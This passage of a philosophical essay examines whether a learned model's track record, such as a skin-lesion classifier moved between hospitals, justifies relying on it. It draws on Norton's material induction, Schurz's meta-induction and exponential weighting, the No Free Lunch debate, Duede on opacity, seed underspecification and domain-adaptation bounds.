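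Norton gives the example of perpetual motion machines. We can be confident that nobody will build one because energy is conserved. Physicists accept the conservation of energy because of James Joule's measurements of heat and work and because of many other results in mechanics, chemistry and electricity, each with its own evidence. Some of this support is circular. Since Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, evidence that mass is conserved has supported the conservation of energy, and vice versa. He thinks such circles are harmless unless someone can show that they lead to contradictions or leave the answer undetermined. They differ from the reasoning of a fortune-teller who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable, which is a test that crystal balls would pass whatever the world was like.

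Norton's theory describes well how scientists justify what they believe, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. Someone who doubts that any past observation bears on tomorrow will doubt all the mutually supporting inferences at once, and Norton's reply gives them little reason to stop. The theory does explain why it is sensible to worry more about hospital B than about hospital A next Tuesday, which Hume's problem leaves unexplained. The managers of hospital A know that they will have the same camera and much the same patients next week, but nobody has yet established the corresponding facts about hospital B.

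De Grefte grants that Norton has dissolved Hume's problem, but argues that reliabilists can do so just as easily, because their view doesn't require anyone to prove that induction is reliable. Norton answers that a process that has been reliable may not remain so, and that people who can't identify the process can't control it. That is a fair criticism of relying on a track record alone, but Norton's own theory has a similar gap. In 2003 he wrote that licensing facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. He now says that his theory concerns which conclusions the evidence supports, not what people are entitled to believe. The managers of hospital B also need to be entitled to believe the conclusion. If the two cameras happen to match but nobody has checked, the managers are in the same position as Norman with his clairvoyant hunches.

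Norton also admits that in a young science some inferences have to rest on hypotheses that lack proper support. The study of why learned models succeed is still largely at that stage. For instance, a dermatologist might assume that a skin model responds to the lesion and not to its surroundings. If true, this assumption would license many inferences, but Lee and colleagues' heat maps give some reason to doubt it.

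## The view that one should follow the best record without assuming it is reliable

Norton's view offers little guidance to people who can't establish the facts that would license an inference. Suppose several companies offer hospital B a skin model, and nobody knows why any of the models works. The managers still have to choose, and meta-induction gives them a rule for weighting the models by their past success. Its defenders claim that anyone who follows the rule will do nearly as well as the best method available, whatever happens, and they can prove this under certain conditions. They don't claim that the best model so far is reliable.

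### Reichenbach's argument

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted in the 1930s that nobody could show that induction works, but argued that it will work if anything does. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* reconstructs his argument, which concerns the "straight rule". This rule estimates how often something will happen in the long run by how often it has happened so far. If this frequency eventually settles down to a limit, the rule's estimates will get as close to that limit as anyone likes. If it doesn't, Reichenbach thought, no method can succeed, so people lose nothing by using induction.

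One problem is that infinitely many other rules also reach the limit. Someone could predict anything for the first million cases and then switch to the straight rule. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer any particular prediction today.

A method can also succeed on a sequence in which the share of 1s has no limit. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) gives the example of a sequence with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The share of 1s keeps swinging between about two-thirds and one-third, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every digit. Induction can even get every prediction wrong. This happens if the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and someone always predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, choosing 1 if they are level. A "counter-inductivist" who predicts the opposite will always be right.

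Reichenbach replied to a similar objection about clairvoyants. If a clairvoyant kept predicting correctly, that success would itself be a frequency, so induction would support trusting the clairvoyant. This is a good reply, but it moves from the record of events to the record of methods, and Reichenbach never worked out how one rule could deal with both. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separates the two kinds of induction. Object-induction predicts events from past events. Meta-induction compares the past success of every available method, including counter-induction and clairvoyance, and favours those that have done well.

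### Weighting methods by their records

The simplest version of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far. This often works, but it can fail completely. Suppose one model labels every lesion a mole, another labels every lesion a melanoma, and the lesions alternate between melanomas and moles, starting with a melanoma. If the managers always use the model with the better record, and use the "mole" model when the records are tied, they will be wrong about every patient, even though each model is right half the time.

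Schurz avoids this by using a result from a branch of computer science called prediction with expert advice. Instead of following one method, the managers average them all:

1. Give each method a weight of 1.
2. For each new case, collect all the methods' predictions and take their weighted average as the forecast.
3. When the right answer comes in, give each method a loss, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible one.
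4. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), then go back to step 2 for the next case. The number η, called the learning rate, determines how heavily an error counts.

Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, each output 1 for melanoma or 0 for a mole, and a biopsy later gives the right answer. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the answer. With η set to 0.693, each error halves a model's weight.

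| Patient | Biopsy | Outputs of X, Y, Z | Weights of X, Y, Z | Forecast | Loss of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, ¼, ½ | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, ¼, ¼ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For patient 3, X and Y output 1 and together hold 1.25 of the total weight of 1.75, so the forecast is 0.71. The forecasts' total loss over the four patients is 1.87. X, the best model, was wrong once, for a loss of 1.

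### The guarantee and its conditions

*MetaCURL* (2024) restates the main theorem from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. After *T* rounds with *m* methods, the total loss of the forecasts exceeds that of the best method by at most ln(*m*)/η + *T*η/8. In the example, this bound is 1.93, and the actual excess was 0.87.

The proof depends on the total weight of all the methods. If a forecast does badly, the methods with most of the weight must have done badly, so the total falls sharply. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best method, which shrinks only when that method makes errors. So if the best method does well, the forecasts can't do badly for long.

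A high η makes the forecasts overreact to single errors, and a low one makes them slow to find the best method. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln(*m*)/*T*). The average loss per round then exceeds the best method's by at most

√(ln(*m*) / (2*T*)).

With four models and 1,000 patients, the bound is about 0.026. It grows slowly with the number of models, and 400 models would raise it only to 0.055.

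The managers need to know *T* in advance to choose this η. If they don't, they can lower η as they go. Chernov (2010) proves in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games"* that the bound is then √(ln(*m*)/*T*), or about 0.037 in the same case. The losses must also have a maximum. If the hospital counts a missed melanoma as ten times worse than a false alarm, losses can reach 10 and the bound is ten times larger.

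Finally, the loss must be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. The distance used in the example satisfies this condition. But removing a mole is a yes-or-no decision, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If the managers' rule isn't random, they will be wrong every time on some sequence of patients, while one of the two models that never change their answer will be right at least half the time. The managers could instead choose at random, operating with probability 0.67, but the guarantee would then apply only to the expected loss.

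The theorem requires no assumptions about the patients. They can change in any way, and they don't have to come from one distribution, as they do for Hoeffding's inequality. The theorem can do without such assumptions because it only limits how far the forecasts fall behind the best method, and that method may itself be poor.

The procedure is closely related to Bayes' theorem. Suppose the methods output probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a method gave to what happened. Sterkenburg explains that with η set to 1, the weights equal the probabilities that Bayes' theorem would assign to the methods, starting from equal priors. The procedure doesn't require anyone to believe that one of the methods is true.

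### From the best record to science

Schurz wants to use this theorem to answer Hume. The theorem shows that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that it always does about as well as the best available method. We also observe that object-induction has so far predicted much better than its rivals, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz says the argument isn't circular, because proving the theorem doesn't require induction.

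This avoids a weakness in the rule-circular defence of induction, which Lipton thought could be informative for people who already reason inductively. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that a counter-inductivist can say counter-induction has failed in the past and therefore, by counter-induction, will succeed in future. The two arguments have the same form, so the form can't be what makes the inductive one good. The theorem, however, gives no comparable support to a rule that favours the methods with the worst records.

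Sterkenburg thinks Schurz comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, but he has several reservations. He avoids defining induction exactly by taking object-induction to be the scientific method, which competes with things like horoscopes. Science then needs an overwhelming lead over its rivals, not just the best record. For example, if science has a weight of 1 and each of 20 rivals has a weight of 0.1, the rivals hold two-thirds of the total and will largely determine the forecast when they agree with each other.

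The argument also justifies following science only while science has the best record. If horoscopes began to predict better, someone using meta-induction would gradually switch to them. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, later developed a method that he thinks can justify general conclusions, not only the next prediction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, examines the step from meta-induction to object-induction and concludes that Schurz hasn't yet solved Hume's problem.

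The managers of hospital B don't need to settle this. They can apply the theorem directly to a short list of models, and a justification that lasts only until the next biopsy result is enough if they keep checking. That justification would be a poor basis for installing a model and leaving it unchecked for five years.

### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, seem to contradict all of this. As the case of the three photographs illustrated, every way of predicting has the same average success if we count all the possible sets of right answers equally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) shows that every rule also has the same chance as any other of doing very well, or of doing very badly. For example, if someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, there are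 128 possible rules for basing each prediction on the days before. Every rule gets all three days right in one of the eight possible histories, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one.

The theorems apply to track records too. Developers often use cross-validation, testing several algorithms on examples held back from training and choosing the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" would choose the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two methods do equally well on cases outside the training data. Wolpert concludes that nobody can show, without making assumptions, that following the best record is better than following the worst.

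The result that the algorithms tie depends on giving every possible world equal weight. Critics replied that this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, since the next answer is then a coin toss whatever has happened before. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies assuming that the world is like this. He says that people who reject equal weights have to defend particular unequal ones. He also points out that the algorithms tie again if we average evenly over all possible ways of weighting the worlds.

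Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this only makes the same assumption one level up. If the probability of the next digit being 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and we weight all these values equally, the overall probability is again ½, as in a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has misplaced the burden of proof, and that he must justify the equal weights because he claims that all algorithms are equivalent. They also see no reason to suppose that worlds have objective probabilities.

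They seem right about this, but a weaker theorem holds without the equal weights. Any rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule is therefore biased towards some kinds of world.

Schurz still has to explain how meta-induction can be optimal if it ties with guessing on average. Suppose there are only ten possible worlds. In nine of them a guesser beats meta-induction by 0.02, and in the tenth meta-induction beats the guesser by 0.18. Their averages are equal, but meta-induction is never more than 0.02 behind, whereas the guesser can be 0.18 behind. Schurz says that over infinitely long sequences, weighting all worlds equally gives a total probability of zero to those in which meta-induction does better, although there are infinitely many of them. He objects to ignoring these worlds, because they are the ones in which intelligent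 prediction has a chance of succeeding.

Wolpert accepts that such "head-to-head" advantages are real, but says that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to care about them. That is true for someone who thinks all the worlds are equally probable, but someone who has no idea how probable they are has a good reason to limit the worst outcome. Wolpert's practical objection is more persuasive. Scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, so a guarantee for people who reweight their methods after every result has little relevance to science.

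Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without using meta-induction. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses. People choose this set using what they know about the problem, and the algorithm needs to do well only relative to that choice. For instance, cross-validation among *m* algorithms with *n* examples has an expected error at most √(ln(*m*)/*n*) above that of the best algorithm, while anti-cross-validation tends towards the worst.

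This bound resembles the one for meta-induction but, like Hoeffding's inequality, gives no assurance about hospital B. People must also justify their choice of candidates, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this leads back to the original problem of induction. They add that deep learning fits their account less well than other methods because the algorithm is hard to separate from the assumptions.

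### Relying on a model beyond its test data

*Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, applies Schurz's ideas to the use of learned models in new domains. It distinguishes two levels of induction. The model generalises from its training examples to new ones, and people predict that the domain where they will use the model is similar enough to the one where they tested it. This human prediction is premise 2 of the track-record argument.

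Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can show, without circularity, that a learned model's predictions in a new domain are reliable. Ordinary training lets a model use any clue that reduces its errors, and its guarantees no longer hold when the data distribution shifts. A newer approach, invariant risk minimisation, uses data from several environments and is meant to keep only the clues that work in all of them. A model trained this way on photographs from six hospitals might learn to ignore the tint of any one camera. But its developers still have to assume that a seventh hospital will differ only in ways that the first six did. They compare this approach to Reichenbach's straight rule because it assumes that what has been stable so far will remain stable.

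They conclude that people can justify relying on a model beyond its test data only by optimality, meaning that the model comes from the best method available, judging by the record so far. People still can't justifiably say that the model will work in the new domain. They therefore want developers to publish each method's successes and failures, as public leaderboards already do, and to include results from real use, which companies often keep private.

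The circularity Spelda and Stritecky describe is Hume's problem of induction, so it gives no special reason to doubt the move to hospital B. Managers who have compared the two hospitals' cameras still have better reason to trust the model than managers who haven't. Spelda and Stritecky's practical advice is good, because a public record of failures in use would help people whichever of these views is correct.

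### A guarantee relative to the methods on the list

The theorem compares the forecasts only with the methods that the managers included. If the best of four models is wrong for 45% of patients, the forecasts can have an average loss of up to about 0.476 and still satisfy the guarantee. If all four models learned to use the same misleading background, as the wolf model used snow, reweighting them won't correct for it.

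Wolpert gives a theoretical version of this problem. For any method of choosing by past success, there are worlds in which it does worse than guessing and the opposite method does better. Schurz replies that his own theorem covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once those include the opposite method's predictions, meta-induction will eventually do as well as that method in such a world. This is a fair reply, but people can only include methods they have thought of and have access to.

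Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz's argument needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods join the list. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) replies to him and to another critic, Eckhart Arnold, by extending the theorem to lists that grow without limit but less than exponentially. This condition seems to matter because, in the formula for a fixed list, if the number of methods doubled every round, ln(*m*) would grow in proportion to *T* and the bound would stay at about 0.59.

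No hospital will have that problem. A hospital's list is more likely to be too short, and because the bound grows so slowly as the list gets longer, the managers can add to it. They could include a rule that always gives the local rate of melanoma, or a dermatologist's forecasts. If they included the dermatologist's, the combined forecasts would do nearly as well as the dermatologist even if every model failed.

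### Feedback in the new domain

The managers also need to know how each method did. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes the standard setting for exponential weights, in which the learner sees every method's loss after each round, even for methods that had little influence on the forecast. Hospital B can obtain these losses by running all the models on each photograph and comparing their outputs with a biopsy result. But if it biopsies only patients with high-risk forecasts, it will rarely discover the melanomas that the forecasts missed, and a model that misses many of them could keep a high weight.

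If nobody checks anything at hospital B, the theorem gives no guarantee there. Copying the leader of a public ranking may be sensible, but the ranking records losses on other people's cases. Spelda and Stritecky discuss domains where checking is impossible, such as the climate of the distant past, which researchers can study only through indirect traces like ice cores and lake sediments. They say that relying on a model in such domains is optimal only relative to what people can currently observe. Even then, "optimal" seems too generous, because no theorem limits the errors that nobody can measure.

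With feedback, meta-induction lets the managers use the record from hospital A cautiously, by basing the starting weights on it. According to Sterkenburg, the bound for a method that starts with a share *w* of the total weight contains ln(1/*w*) in place of ln(*m*). Suppose the model with the best record at hospital A starts with 97% of the weight, and three others start with 1% each. If η is chosen to suit the smallest share and the managers check every case, their average loss over 1,000 patients will be at most 0.048 above the best model's, compared with 0.026 with equal starting weights. They can therefore rely heavily on the old record from the first patient, since the 0.048 limit holds even if the record is misleading and one of the other models is best.

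## The view that a record is not enough when the model is opaque

Meta-induction lets the managers of hospital B use a model they don't understand, as long as they keep checking it. Duede asks what could justify relying on such a model when people can't check its outputs. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on the model, but denies that a track record alone is enough. He also denies that they can rely on the model for the same reasons they rely on thermometers, simulations or experts.

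Duede's argument is about cases where scientists treat a network's output itself as a claim about the world. It doesn't apply when, for example, astronomers use a network to pick out galaxies and can confirm each one themselves. The network then only saves them time, and it doesn't matter how it works.

A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and repeat every multiplication, but usually can't work out what those steps have to do with skin disease. Boge and Paul Grünke, extending a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, distinguish degrees of opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. It is essentially opaque if that person can't know it all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can.

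### Rare cases

Duede dismisses the record of deep learning in general, which leaves the particular model's record on its test data. He doubts that record too, partly because of rare cases. In many domains the data have fat tails, so extreme or unusual cases occur much more often than they would under a bell curve. A test set from such a domain can include many unusual cases and still miss most kinds of them.

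Suppose that one in ten of hospital A's patients has one of 200 rare conditions, each affecting one patient in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 patients will miss any particular condition with probability (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. On average, the sample will miss 121 of the 200 conditions, and about 6% of future patients will have one of the missed conditions.

But this doesn't undermine the model's overall success rate. The sample will also include about 100 patients with one rare condition or another. If the model got only 20 of the 1,000 cases wrong, it was right about at least 80 of those 100. Hoeffding's inequality holds however fat the tails are, because each diagnosis counts as either right or wrong, so no single case can change the average much. Fat tails matter more where errors have no upper limit. If a model forecasts the cost of floods, its error on one extreme flood could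 outweigh all its earlier successes. Fat tails also matter at a new hospital, where the rare conditions may be different.

### Fifty copies of one network

Duede's other doubt, about underspecification, is more serious. A number called the random seed usually determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, changing only the seed. On the usual test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

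Pixelation lowered the average score by much more than the copies differed from one another. But the differences matter to Duede's argument. All 50 copies had the same training data, the same code and almost the same test score, so those facts can't be used to predict which copies will do better on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Networks with similar scores on the standard test differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

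Newer models with nearly identical records in one domain can also perform very differently in another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted an existing speech-recognition model six times, using the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run began from identical weights, so changing the random seed could affect only things like the order of the examples. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on audiobook speech held out of training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Anyone who chose the version with the best record on audiobooks would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

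The error margins that researchers usually report don't cover luck in training. In another test by Ginjala and colleagues, the 95% interval for one version's error rate on Black speakers was 1.76 points wide, but the six versions' rates spanned 4.68 points. The interval allows only for luck in which recordings were in the test set. Such an interval is fine for a hospital that keeps one model unchanged. But if the developer retrains it, even with the same data and code, the hospital has a new model, and the old record may be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar cases. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between groups of speakers but didn't remove it.

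Products are harder to compare for the same reason. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers need more evidence to call one medical-imaging model better than another once they allow for differences between random seeds.

A developer might respond by training many versions, putting them through a stress test and keeping the best. This helps only if a version that does well on one test tends to do well on the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks by how often researchers could prove that tiny changes to an image would not alter the network's answer. For handwritten digits, the networks' scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a network that looked good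 on the first test set may just have been lucky.

### What transparency would add

Underspecification can also occur in a model that everyone understands. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is how many people an infected person infects per day and *D* is how many days people stay infectious. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day. The two settings in the table fit this rate equally well, but they lead to very different epidemics.

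| | β = 0.3, *D* = 5 | β = 0.15, *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of people infectious at the peak | 6% | 30% |
| Share who eventually catch the disease | 58% | 94% |

Because the model is transparent, epidemiologists can see what they need to measure. They can study patients to learn how long people stay infectious, without waiting for the epidemic to peak. Someone choosing among 50 networks that all score about 76% does not know what to measure.

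Duede also says that opacity makes it hard for scientists to discard the bad models from a set that look equally good, because they can't see what assumptions each model has built in. That is true, but scientists can also discard models without inspecting them. The stress tests exposed differences between the 50 networks without anyone understanding how the networks worked. But when people have no right answers from the new domain to test against, knowing what to measure could help a great deal.

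### Thermometers, simulations and experts

Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that standard error analysis isn't enough to judge deep networks without also considering how the networks differ from ordinary scientific models. Duede similarly compares deep networks with other things scientists rely on.

He starts with physical instruments. People used mercury thermometers before they had a theory of why mercury expands, and seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without understanding refraction. He thinks they were justified because they had good reason to believe that a regular physical process connected the instrument to what it measured. Once they had found the conditions in which the instrument worked, they could rely on that process. In a network, a mathematical function produced by training connects the photograph to the diagnosis,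 and no law of nature ensures that this function gives the right answer.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a network can be as consistent as mercury and thermometers have limits too. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a thermometer with a perfect record in Rome might be useless in a Siberian winter. The more important difference is that a thermometer's limits are easy to find, because its users can heat and cool it step by step until it fails. Even a small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can test a network on every combination of values.

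Duede requires more understanding for simulations, because people design the whole procedure. Scientists who simulate a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) know the equations of motion, how the computer approximates a solution, and when that approximation works. They can't check every step in practice, but in principle they could do the calculation by hand, knowing what each step was for. Someone could also work through a network by hand, but they wouldn't know what rule, if any, the arithmetic followed, or when that rule applied.

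*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that some simulations are also opaque, including those of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. If so, the difference between simulations and networks is partly one of degree. Astronomers still know which physical equations they put into a simulation, whereas a network's developers don't give it a theory of skin disease to follow.

Experts can give reasons for what they say. When a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, the physicist may reasonably accept it because of the mathematician's reputation and because other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede thinks this is acceptable only because somebody qualified can evaluate the proof. He is willing to suppose that networks have reasons for their outputs, but then nobody can evaluate those reasons. Heat maps like the ones Lee and colleagues made don't solve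 the problem, because researchers have to infer from them what the network was responding to, whereas they can ask an expert directly.

Dermatologists fit this account less well than mathematicians. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and think of reasons only afterwards, and those reasons may not explain why she was right. Grote and colleagues mention a wider debate about whether human reasoning is less opaque than a network's. Hospitals trust dermatologists, too, partly because of their track record of correct diagnoses.

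*Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold 2 to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have properly tested it and shown that it is reliable in the context in question. On this view, test results can justify trust, whereas Duede wants reasons that someone can evaluate. This seems right for the kinds of protein AlphaFold 2 has been tested on. But the argument does not justify hospital B's managers in relying on hospital A's tests, because those tests were done in a different context.

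*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which experts test the model and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that they have tested it properly. Because these tests measure the model's overall record, a patient who asks why her mole is harmless would learn only how often the model is right about moles.

### Duede's positive proposal

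Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification. He suggests it might come from studying a network by observation and experiment, as researchers would a cell or a star, and using what they learn to decide when to rely on it. He describes the techniques as "still nascent but promising".

This proposal is thin, and Grote and colleagues complain that he doesn't explain what the new kind of justification would look like, apart from better interpretation tools. They also point out that those tools can be wrong. Different tools sometimes disagree about the same model, and people can deliberately fool them. Researchers have made progress since 2022, but anyone who relies on such a tool still needs evidence that it works. An obvious way to get it is to test the tool on networks whose workings are already known. That would give the tool its own track record, and we would still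 need to ask whether that record carries over to other networks.

An accurate account of a network may also leave out why it succeeds. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* considers researchers who allow only models built to match the real causes of a phenomenon. If the finished model has the right structure, that is because the researchers assumed that structure, not because they discovered it by interpreting the model.

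But people don't always need a full account of a model. Someone who knew that the wolf model relied on snow could predict errors on images with grass, even without understanding the rest of the model.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

Durán holds that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm without seeing inside it, and those who agree can point to medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, although why it works is still uncertain.

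Plausible explanations have sometimes been worse guides than trials. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements were developing it more often than those who didn't. For a long time surgeons also treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop it returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

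These cases show that Duede goes too far in denying that a record alone can justify belief in a model's reliability. If trials can justify giving lithium to patients like those who took part, a proper test at hospital A can justify using an opaque model on similar patients there.

The drugs' records were less dependable for new groups of patients. In the 1950s doctors gave newborn babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which worked well in adults. Some of the babies died because their livers could not clear the drug fast enough. Aspirin's long record in adults contained no sign of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that mainly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers found that link around 1980 by studying children who had fallen ill. They already knew how aspirin relieves pain, but they had not discovered the danger from that knowledge.

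Doctors often prescribe drugs to people who are older or sicker than those in the trials, and many of these patients benefit. Doctors rely on their knowledge of how bodies differ as well as on the drug's record. For example, they know to be careful when giving lithium to patients with weak kidneys, because the kidneys remove it from the blood, even though nobody is sure how lithium affects mood.

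Hospital B's managers have much less knowledge of this kind about skin models, but they can run a new trial far more cheaply and safely than a drug company can. If the hospital has stored photographs of patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed, the managers can test the model on those photographs before it affects anyone's treatment.

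## What must stay the same for a record to carry over

If hospital B has photographs with confirmed diagnoses, its managers can test the model on them. If it has only the photographs, they have to judge from hospital A's record and what they can learn about how the two hospitals differ. Views differ on how far anyone can do this in advance. Ratti and Zuchowski expect developers to map a model's limits before people use it elsewhere, while Norton thinks each inference depends on local facts that no general rule can supply. Learning theorists have worked on the same problem, which they call domain adaptation, for about twenty years. They have found conditions that guarantee accuracy will carry over, but have also shown that nobody can check all of them without some right answers from the new domain.

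### Kinds of shift

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sorts distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers doesn't. Hospital B might have more elderly patients, and so more photographs of age spots, but a given photograph would be just as likely to show a melanoma there as at hospital A.

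Under concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a model that predicts whether flu patients will have complications. If doctors later count more things as complications, the right answer changes for some patients even though the patients have not. Something similar would happen if hospital B's pathologists used "melanoma" for borderline lesions that hospital A's pathologists call moles.

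Hospital B may also have kinds of inputs that hospital A never had. If nobody at hospital A ever photographed a lesion under a fingernail, the model's record there includes no results on such lesions.

A change in how common a disease is changes the mix of patients and also the relation between a photograph and its diagnosis. Suppose an irregular brown patch appears in 20% of melanomas and 1% of harmless moles at both hospitals. At hospital A, where one patient in twenty has melanoma, about 51% of patients with the patch have melanoma. At hospital B, where one in five has melanoma, the figure is 83%. Each condition looks the same at both hospitals, but a given photograph implies a different chance of melanoma. Kouw and Loog call this prior shift, and others call it label shift.

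Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Real moves between hospitals may not fit any of these types exactly. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a mixture of covariate and label shift, because critics have found either assumption alone too narrow for common tasks.

### A limit on the error in the new domain

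*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known result about how much worse a model can do after a move. The result applies to models that choose between two answers, such as "melanoma" or "mole". The proof uses a set of diagnostic rules that includes the model, such as all the rules that a network of a certain design could compute. The joint rule is the one in this set with the lowest combined error, which is its error rate at hospital A plus its error rate at hospital B. The argument works even if nobody knows which rule that is.

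1. If the model is wrong about a patient at hospital B, either the joint rule is wrong about that patient too or the model and the joint rule disagree. So the model's error rate at B is at most the joint rule's error rate at B plus how often they disagree there.
2. The model and the joint rule may disagree more often at B than at A, but only by as much as the largest such gap for any two rules in the set.
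3. At hospital A, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at most as often as their two error rates at A added together.

Putting these steps together gives

error at B ≤ error at A + ½*d* + λ.

Here *d* is twice the largest gap in step 2, and λ is the joint rule's combined error. Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of patients at hospital A, the largest gap is 10 percentage points, and the joint rule is wrong for 0.4% of patients at A and 0.6% at B. The model and the joint rule then disagree on at most 2.4% of patients at A and, with the gap added, at most 12.4% at B. Since the joint rule is itself wrong for 0.6% of patients at B, the model is wrong for at most 13% there.

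| Part of the limit | Example | What the managers need to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error at hospital A | 2% | Diagnosed cases from A |
| Half of *d* | 10% | Photographs from both hospitals, without diagnoses |
| λ | 1% | Diagnosed cases from both hospitals |
| Limit on the model's error at hospital B | 13% | All of these |

The model might do much better than this. The bound only excludes an error rate above 13%.

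To estimate *d*, the managers can mix photographs from the two hospitals and train a second classifier to guess which hospital each came from. Strictly, this classifier must work by marking the photographs on which two rules in the set disagree. If the best such classifier is wrong on about 45% of each hospital's photographs, it does little better than chance, and half of *d* is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it is never wrong, half of *d* is 1, and the bound is useless. This could happen just because the hospitals' cameras tint photographs slightly differently, even if the tint doesn't affect the model's diagnoses.

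For most sets of rules, finding the best classifier would take far too long, so people settle for a good one, which makes *d* look smaller than it is. The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating *d* from a sample. This allowance grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. With 10,000 photographs from each hospital and a VC dimension of only 100, the allowance at 95% confidence is 178 percentage points, and deep networks are much more flexible than such a set of rules. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for calculating a safe limit.

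The managers have a different problem with λ, because it depends on the right answers at hospital B. Suppose one kind of lesion affects 3% of patients at each hospital, and pathologists call it a mole at A and a melanoma at B. Any rule will be wrong about these lesions at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 3%, however many photographs the managers compare. Most of the bounds that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* contain a term that nobody can estimate in this situation.

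People can still have reasons to think λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues expect a spam filter to work for a new user because users generally agree about what counts as spam. Similarly, a dermatologist who moves to another city doesn't usually have to relearn dermatology, which suggests that a single rule can work in both places.

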